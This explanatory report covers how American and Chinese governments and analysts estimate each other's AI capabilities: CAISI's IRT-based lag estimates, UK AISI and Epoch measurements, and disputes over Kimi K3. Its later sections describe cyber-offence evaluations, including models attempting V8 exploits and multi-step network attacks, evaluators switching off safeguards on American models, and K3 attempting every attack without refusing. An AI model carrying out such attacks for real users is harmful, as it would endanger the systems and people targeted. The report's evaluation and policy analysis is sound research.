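# How the United States and China judge each other's AI capabilities from public signals

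## What are the two sides trying to find out, and why is it hard?

Almost all of the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems are in the United States and China, and both governments treat AI as a contest. President Donald Trump told reporters on 13 September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported that on the same day a top Chinese official described AI as the main battleground of his country's rivalry with the United States.

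Companies and officials in the United States and China act on estimates of how far along the other side is in AI. These estimates can affect how much they spend, how long they test a new system before releasing it, and which chips they allow across a border. Wrong estimates can do serious harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, later came to believe that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their lack of caution. The paper proposes a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yet people estimating a rival's progress in AI rely mostly on what the rival chooses to release.

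An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Training and running models takes computing power, or compute, and frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run, test and alter these open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only by sending requests to the developer's service, if at all. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

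### The developers and the governments

The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which some news reports now call SpaceXAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, whose R1 model triggered a fall in stock markets in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading public American model on one widely used index and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading Chinese one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

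In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said that many Chinese firms publish open weights with detailed technical reports, while most of the top American models remain closed. Americans can therefore examine the inner workings of a leading Chinese model on their own machines. People in China can usually use a leading American model only as a service, and some of these services are not offered there. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude in China, so users there reach it through private networks and intermediaries, according to The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

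Both governments watch these companies. The US Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Beijing rejected the accusation. In an article that month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named the American models Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find software weaknesses and turn them into weapons.

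### Four different things to know about a rival

Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish four things: what the rival's best internal model can do, what its released model can do, what a test of the released model shows, and what the rival intends.

Two Anthropic models from June 2026 show how much an internal model can differ from a released one. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security startup, explained the difference in Hendrix's interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same base, but Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive hacking work, added a filter to block malicious requests, and released only Fable to the public. An outsider's measurements of Fable's hacking ability therefore reflected these restrictions as well as the model's underlying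 ability.

A test also measures only part of a model's ability. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a 2026 paper on risk management in government, describes current capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well in hard domains but still fail at some forms of counting or spatial reasoning. A high score on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about another set, and weaker still about reliability in daily use. Stamos's comments on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 show how quickly people go beyond the evidence. On the day of its release, he could point to coding scores close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. He acknowledged that nobody had yet published an evaluation of its security skills, but he guaranteed that it could do everything for which the US government had just forced Fable offline. He may well have been right, since coding and finding bugs draw on related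 skills, but he was still inferring one ability from another.

Each side has to judge the other's intentions separately from its capabilities, because two countries with equally good models could want quite different things from them. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, health care, research and government services. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly found that people in Washington sometimes talk of a "race to AGI", while the debate in Beijing is about economic and industrial uses. But companies do not always share their government's aims, and Chan noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about trying to achieve AGI. An interest in industrial uses also does not rule out an interest in weapons, and Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence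 and attack. Official plans are good evidence of a state's priorities, but the absence of a goal from those plans is poor evidence that the state has given it up.

Confusing these categories produces predictable errors. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American beliefs about Chinese advantages mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. One of her examples is China's electricity supply, which is about twice as large as America's. Most of it goes to industry, and using it for AI requires advanced chips. She also describes a fear that China has some secret advantage that benchmarks don't measure, a fear that no test result can remove.

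### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and none of them answers all four.

- Released models are the firmest evidence, because outsiders can test them directly. A release sets a minimum: the developer had at least this much ability on that date. It sets no maximum, and if the developer relied on distillation, it says less about what the developer could have built alone.
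- Benchmark claims, meaning the scores that developers publish for their own models, show how a model did on tasks and under conditions that its maker chose.
- Research papers and technical reports show which methods a laboratory understands. Chan cited them as evidence of genuine Chinese innovation that distillation could not fully explain. A laboratory can leave its best ideas out.
- Chips and data centres indicate how large a training effort a country could support. They do not show how efficiently its engineers use the hardware.
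- Spending shows commitment. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, by Chan's account, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. The totals do not separate research on the next model from the cost of serving customers with the present one.
- Statements by staff and executives can draw on inside knowledge that no outsider has. The speaker usually also wants something.
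- Espionage can reach unreleased models and private plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists cyber operations, human intelligence and compromised supply chains among the ways to get at AI capabilities. Governments rarely publish what their spies find, so outsiders cannot check it.

Even hardware can be hard to track, although data centres are large and use a lot of power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that intelligence analysts could use grid data to follow the energy use of Chinese data centres, and could also monitor chip smuggling and the work of key researchers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less confident about finding hidden sites. They prefer to track chips, because few companies make them and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many data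 centres. A chip's location also may not show who is using it. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government disputed the allegation, and Moonshot had not responded. If the allegation is true, a count of the chips inside China would have missed some of the chips Moonshot was using.

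Two companies with the same number of chips could be making very different progress towards their next models if one uses more of its compute for research. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that meeting delivery requirements used up most of his side's compute, whereas OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research (*The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translated transcript published by ChinaTalk).

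Statements like Lin's are useful but need more care than other signals. The Washington Times (2025) reported that before DeepSeek's rise, OpenAI had told senior US officials, including members of the National Security Council, how far ahead of the competition it believed it was. DeepSeek then surprised researchers and officials. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a later analysis suggesting that a simple extrapolation of known trends could have predicted DeepSeek's performance. If so, public data would have given the officials a better estimate than a briefing from one of the competitors.

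Companies also have a commercial interest in what governments believe about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Anthropic says that a shortage of compute limits China's laboratories, which have stayed close to America's by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for controls on chip exports. The company's account may be true, but it needs support from someone with less at stake.

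### Shadow boxing

The United States and China are competing in AI, and each has to estimate the abilities of a rival that chooses how much to show. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the race as "a competition in the dark" and observed that nobody could say with confidence which of any two models was smarter, because there were no good measures and no agreement on what the technology should do.

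Some of the difficulty comes from deliberate secrecy. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to conceal the models, data and evaluation standards they use in diplomacy, intelligence and security, so the most consequential uses are the least visible. AI capabilities are also hard to assess because the work requires expertise in everything from semiconductor manufacturing to power generation. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* adds that analysts are unsure which factors to put first and how they interact. As a result, two competent analysts could reasonably disagree even with the same facts.

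People make opposite guesses about the models they can't see. In June 2026, Stamos warned Americans against assuming that they had the best models. "It is quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," he said of the Chinese in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Five months earlier, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, had told the Beijing conference that China might still be falling further behind the United States, because most American models are closed.

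Both men could be right that the other country holds strong models in reserve. They disagree about whose reserve matters more, and comparing released models cannot settle that. Stamos did not identify any particular Chinese model. He was also campaigning against the government's order on Fable and Mythos, and doubt about the American lead helped his case. His warning is best read as a claim about what Americans cannot rule out. In the same article, Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, said that China lacks the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. His point applies to secret models as much as to public ones, since a developer needs chips to train either. It makes a large hidden Chinese lead less likely, though how much less depends on how many chips Chinese developers can actually use, which is one of the things Washington is trying to find out.

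## How is the gap between models measured?

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare released models. The simplest subtract one model's score from another's. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports one such estimate by Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's latest score on the LiveBench benchmark was 81.1 and Anthropic's best was 83.4, so Lea put the Chinese lag at 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year.

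A percentage like that is hard to use. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek needs two weeks or a year to gain the missing points, and it varies greatly from test to test. In late November 2026, less than two months after Lea's report, Tom's Hardware gave the leading American and Chinese scores on a different index as 65 and 47, a lag of 28%. A government that wants to know how long it could safely slow down needs a figure in months.

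### From scores to months

CAISI (2026) set out one way of making the conversion when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agency starts by giving many models many tasks and recording which tasks each model solves. It then fits a statistical model inspired by item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for scoring exams. A raw exam mark depends on how hard the paper was, so IRT estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

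P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests they take overlap enough to put every model on the same scale.

The results are easiest to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a fixed gain in ability multiplies a model's odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets the scale so that gaining 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, as in chess ratings, and gaining 200 multiplies them by about 3.

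A model that solves 30% of the tasks at some level of difficulty has odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A model with 200 more points has odds of about 1.36 on the same tasks and solves about 58% of them. With 400 more points than the first model, the odds are 4.3 and the success rate is 81%. Another 400 points would raise the rate only to 98%. Equal gains in ability therefore raise the score less as it approaches 100%, which is one reason to distrust a gap like Lea's 3%.

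The last step is to plot each model's ability against its release date. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI counts a model as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. It then draws a straight line through the frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, because that is when frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning. The lag, read from the plot, is the time between the leader reaching a given level of ability and the follower reaching it.

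### Looking back and looking forward

A lag found in this way is a backward-looking gap. It measures how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current one. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) draws this distinction and notes that people usually mean the backward-looking gap, since the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and future growth.

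The backward-looking gap is the time the leader took to progress from the follower's current level of ability to the leader's current level. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will take to make the same progress. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed.

Suppose the leader now gains 400 points a year, up from 200, while the follower still gains 200. If the follower is 200 points behind, the leader covered that distance in six months, but the follower will need a year. An official who took "six months" as the time left before the rival reached the leader's current level would have twice as long as he thought. He could also have less time than he thought, because catching up may be easier than going first once the leader has shown what works.

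The gap is also hard to measure because scores rise in jumps, when developers release new models. Suppose the leader releases a 1,000-point model in January and a 1,200-point model in July, and the follower releases an 1,100-point model in September. The leader never released an 1,100-point model, so the gap is eight months if counted from the January model and two if counted from the July model. A straight line between the leader's two models reaches 1,100 points in April, which gives a gap of five months. scaling01 prefers smooth lines fitted through many releases because they treat both sides alike, but accepts that they can hide a real break in the trend.

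Now suppose the leader also releases a 1,500-point model in September. The backward-looking gap doesn't change, because the release doesn't affect the age of the leader's old models. But the follower now has to gain 400 points to match the leader's best model, up from 100. Anyone who follows only the backward-looking gap will miss a sudden American or Chinese advance on the day it happens.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

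In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five domains, and published the results on 1 May. The agency ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out from the public, because a public test's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI built the other, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. The hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult security challenges.

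| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
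| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Estimated ability, in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI used a larger comparison set of 35 models and 16 benchmarks to turn V4 Pro's 800 points into a date. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and that it lagged the frontier by about eight months.

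GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means that it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The percentages in the table differ by less because every benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither does.

The statistical error is fairly small. American models gained roughly 200 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so an error of 28 points equals about a month of progress either way. The choice of benchmarks matters much more. According to CAISI, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own technical report. So the model was two or eight months behind, depending on whose tests one used.

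The table shows where the extra months come from. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The mathematics contests had become too easy to separate the leading models, with every score at 90% or above. Leaked questions could be at most part of the reason V4 Pro did worse on the two held-out tests, because it also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which is public. V4 Pro was probably close to the best American models at answering self-contained questions and well behind them at unfamiliar puzzles and long practical tasks. If so, DeepSeek's claim of near parity and CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap could both be accurate for the tests each used, though CAISI's tests covered a wider range of work.

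The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap and contrasted it with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into a score out of 100. On that index, the gap between the two countries had stayed roughly constant. CAISI made a more modest claim, that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months. The two charts may also conflict less than they appear to, because if progress speeds up in both countries, the gap can grow in points while staying the same in months.

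### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. In this evaluation, abstract reasoning had one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and mathematics had three. If the same weights were used for V4 Pro's score, ARC-AGI-2, on which the model did poorly, counted as much as all three mathematics benchmarks combined, on which it did well. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but IRT does not require them, and different weights would change the estimated gap in months.

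CAISI says it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results. This partly answers the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly, but it does not show that the set was a fair sample of what people want from AI. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench. Publishing the test would let others verify the result, but it would also let developers train on it.

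The one-parameter formula simplifies by placing every model on a single line from weak to strong, but a model that is good at mathematics and bad at hacking has no natural place on that line. In guidance on a related problem, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that some statistical models estimate the wider accuracy more precisely only by adding assumptions. "Eight months behind" is a claim about this wider kind of performance. The error of 28 points measures how precisely CAISI located V4 Pro on the line, but not whether a single line describes the model well.

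Other critics point to CAISI's position in government. The Decoder remarked that the agency "likely has its own political agenda". Its mandate does go beyond measurement. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international AI competition, according to NIST. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* noted. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks under that name, which include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. The agency also relies on the goodwill of the American companies it compares with Chinese ones, because, by CAISSI's account, they submit models for pre-release testing voluntarily.

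These interests could push the numbers either way. A long Chinese lag makes American industry look good and suggests that the Commerce Department's chip controls are working, while a short one supports the case for tighter controls and a bigger testing agency. Comparing results from testers with different interests is a better check, and on hacking ability another government's results are similar. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, close to where CAISI had put the model overall. UK AISI works with CAISI, so the agreement is not fully independent, but it makes a large political distortion less likely.

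### CAISI's other reports

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models, in September 2025, found that they lagged behind the best American ones. Its next major evaluation was of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and did not say how many months it lagged behind American models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on a hacking benchmark on which GPT-5 scored 73.5%. V4 Pro showed a similar pattern of scores the following spring.

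By July 2026 the gap seemed to be narrowing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, for which CAISI fitted a separate IRT model, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. UK AISI also found Opus 4.6 to be the closest match. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability higher, roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

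The drop from eight months to six may partly reflect a change of tests. Both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were tested on eight of the same benchmarks, and on seven of them their scores differed by only about two percentage points or less, sometimes in V4 Pro's favour. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on the hacking challenges, at 39% against an estimated 32%. Although CAISI commits to fixed benchmarks within an evaluation, it changed them between these two. The July evaluation dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly, and added a benchmark for building software exploits.

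CAISI took some care to show GLM-5.2 at its best. It ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also tested the leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. But careful set-up cannot make up for missing tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later, estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than any other model's.

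### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to CAISI's scale is the Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Qian, some people in the field regard the ECI as the most reliable single measure available. It also uses IRT, but it is based on models' scores on whole benchmarks, whereas CAISI uses results on individual tasks.

As scaling01 explains, the method estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A steeper slope separates models of similar ability better, because a slightly better model scores much higher. The fit then gives each model the ability that best predicts all its scores. In a common form of this method, the expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty))). CAISI's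 formula is the special case in which every slope equals one.

Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, and scaling01 uses it to show how the prediction works. On that version, a model needs an ability of just under 130 to score 50% on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Based on its ability, Claude 3 Opus's predicted score is just under 50%, and its actual score was 50.4%.

A weighted average such as the Artificial Analysis index depends on someone's opinion of how much each benchmark should count. The ECI relies less on such opinions, and a model does not need a score on every benchmark. scaling01 complains that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and that it does not account for how difficult each benchmark is, and concludes that it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. In July 2026, just after Moonshot released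 Kimi K3, the same analyst fitted trend lines to both indices. The Chinese lag was 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lines crossed in late 2027, and 6.1 months on the ECI, where they never crossed.

The ECI data also show how much the two kinds of gap can differ. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, by March 2027. That is a forward-looking gap of eleven months, with a plausible range of about nine to fourteen, compared with a backward-looking gap of six months. The projection assumes that Chinese progress stays linear, and it uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview because Epoch had not published one. Unlike most claims in this field, it can be checked fairly soon.

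Over a longer period, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. That average is close to the eight months estimated by CAISI, which, unlike Epoch, is part of the US government. But the two estimates share some public benchmarks, and both reduce a model's abilities to one number, so a fault in that approach would affect both.

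Converting between points and months also requires care. Epoch AI reported that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. But it also reported that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The leading developers may have been moving faster than their long-run trend in early 2026, or counting from individual releases may have shortened the gap, as it did when the follower's September model came only two months after a better one. The four-month figure also compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, so it isn't strictly a measure of China's lag.

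The estimates had changed again by late November, when Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch report that put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, and suggested that the Chinese lag could reach nine months if American companies managed to stop distillation. Only the six-to-seven-month figure is a measurement, since the nine months is a guess about the effects of a policy. The 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index that month is hard to compare with earlier ones because the company had recently changed its methodology and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

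## Why do tests of the same model disagree?

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and commentators soon put it anywhere from a few weeks to half a year behind the best American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited rankings by the evaluator Arena, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that visitors see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the gap was at least four months and probably about six. Moonshot's own launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledged that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

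These people were all judging the same model and could all have been using accurate scores. They disagreed about which tests mattered and how to estimate the capability gap from the results.

### One analyst, several gaps

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. That looks close to parity with the American frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 ranked third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

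The analyst then worked out the gap in several ways. The results, in months, were:

| Method | Artificial Analysis index | Estimated Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the two American models nearest to K3 in score | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Single estimate between those two models | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Distance between the two countries' trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Looking forward, time for China to match Claude Mythos Preview | not calculated | 11 (range 8.7 to 14.4) |

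K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after its Opus 4.8, which gives the 1.2 and 1.6 months in the top row. On the Epoch index, K3 scored between two older models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro.

Moving across a row of the table changes the data but not the method, and adds three to four months to the estimated lag of Moonshot's K3. This is because K3 gets less credit on the Epoch index for the practical agent and coding tasks it does best. K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where Epoch's early results put it behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

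The definition of the lag changes from row to row in the table. The trend lines give a longer lag than the nearest models do because K3 was better than earlier Chinese releases would have predicted. In July, nobody could tell whether K3 marked a lasting acceleration or was a lucky outlier. If it marked an acceleration, the trend lines overstate the current gap, and if it was an outlier, the nearest models understate it.

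The largest jump, from 6 months to 11, comes from looking forward instead of back. The 11 months are counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April. When K3 appeared, more than three of those months had passed, so the projected date of March 2027 was less than eight months away. An official asking how much time was left would have needed that shorter figure.

The Epoch column is also less certain than its decimals suggest. Epoch had not yet published an overall score for K3, so scaling01 first converted K3's Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3. The analyst later calculated 155.5 from a few test results, some from Epoch and some from Moonshot itself. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 points a year. At that pace, the 2.8-point difference equals more than two months of progress, and the 90% confidence interval around the second score, from 153.9 to 158.2, covers almost four months.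 "About five months" is a fair summary, but three or seven would not be surprising.

### The hacking tests

None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested hacking. The British and American testing institutes tested some hacking skills a week after the launch, and K3 was much further behind on those tests than on Moonshot's benchmarks.

UK AISI and CAISI's main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tracks how far the model gets towards a working attack. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. In their tests, K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable American models reached it on an average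 of 20.

The benchmark also gives credit for the earlier stages, and K3 scored 32% with that credit included. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's score was therefore about two-fifths of the leaders' average with partial credit, and zero without it. For a defender worried about finished attacks, the count of completed exploits is more useful. It is also fairly strong evidence despite the small sample, because a model that could succeed on one such task in ten would fail all 41 only about 1% of the time.

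The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable models in earlier testing. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 40%, so the average number of steps is a better guide.

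The institutes called the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements allowed them to run only a selection of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, which tests flaws in one browser component. That is a narrow sample even of exploit development, and it provides little evidence of other hacking skills. The simulated network has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately built in. Completing it shows that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network.

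The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2. This allows a fair comparison of ability, but a criminal would be using the public versions, which have their safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so an attacker may find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

### UK AISI's estimate for open-weight models

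The joint assessment of K3 did not give a lag in months. The best source for that is UK AISI's wider study of open-weight models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which is the source of the four-to-seven-month estimate. UK AISI published it before testing K3 on the same basis.

Both ends of that range come from GLM-5.2. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, at four levels of difficulty from technical novice to expert. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, the network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked five months behind on the narrow tasks but did worse on the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not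 been at the hacking frontier even when new.

UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. When a model stalls partway through a network, the institute also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A developer might be able to fix the second problem without teaching the model anything about security.

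The range is narrower than the six to ten months the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general index moved slightly the other way. The average lag in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) was a little longer than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. Open-weight developers may have gained ground in hacking and lost some elsewhere, but both changes are small enough that they could reflect the timing of model releases.

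The British institute did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and the true gap may be shorter than it estimated. It found GLM-5.2 level with American models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. The institute says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A lag of four to seven months is therefore compatible with K3's poor showing against the newest American models.

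### The choice of tests

Twelve of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision and 12 tested agents, meaning models that carry out many steps using software tools. Another 8 tested coding, and only 3 tested reasoning and knowledge. As scaling01 noted, there were no tests of long documents, biology or chemistry, and no serious mathematics beyond a few questions inside other benchmarks. Counting wins worsens this imbalance because every benchmark counts equally, however much it overlaps with others. A developer whose model is good at vision can raise the model's total by adding more vision tests.

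Moonshot also wrote some tests of its own. In one, each model had up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of low-level code for graphics chips, and K3 was competitive with Fable 5. The test probably favoured K3, because the tasks included code for Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, two components of K3's design. K3 may well be excellent at this kind of work, though. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of its engineers' work of this kind, and scaling01 reports that K3 was also at the frontier on KernelBench, another test of the same skill.

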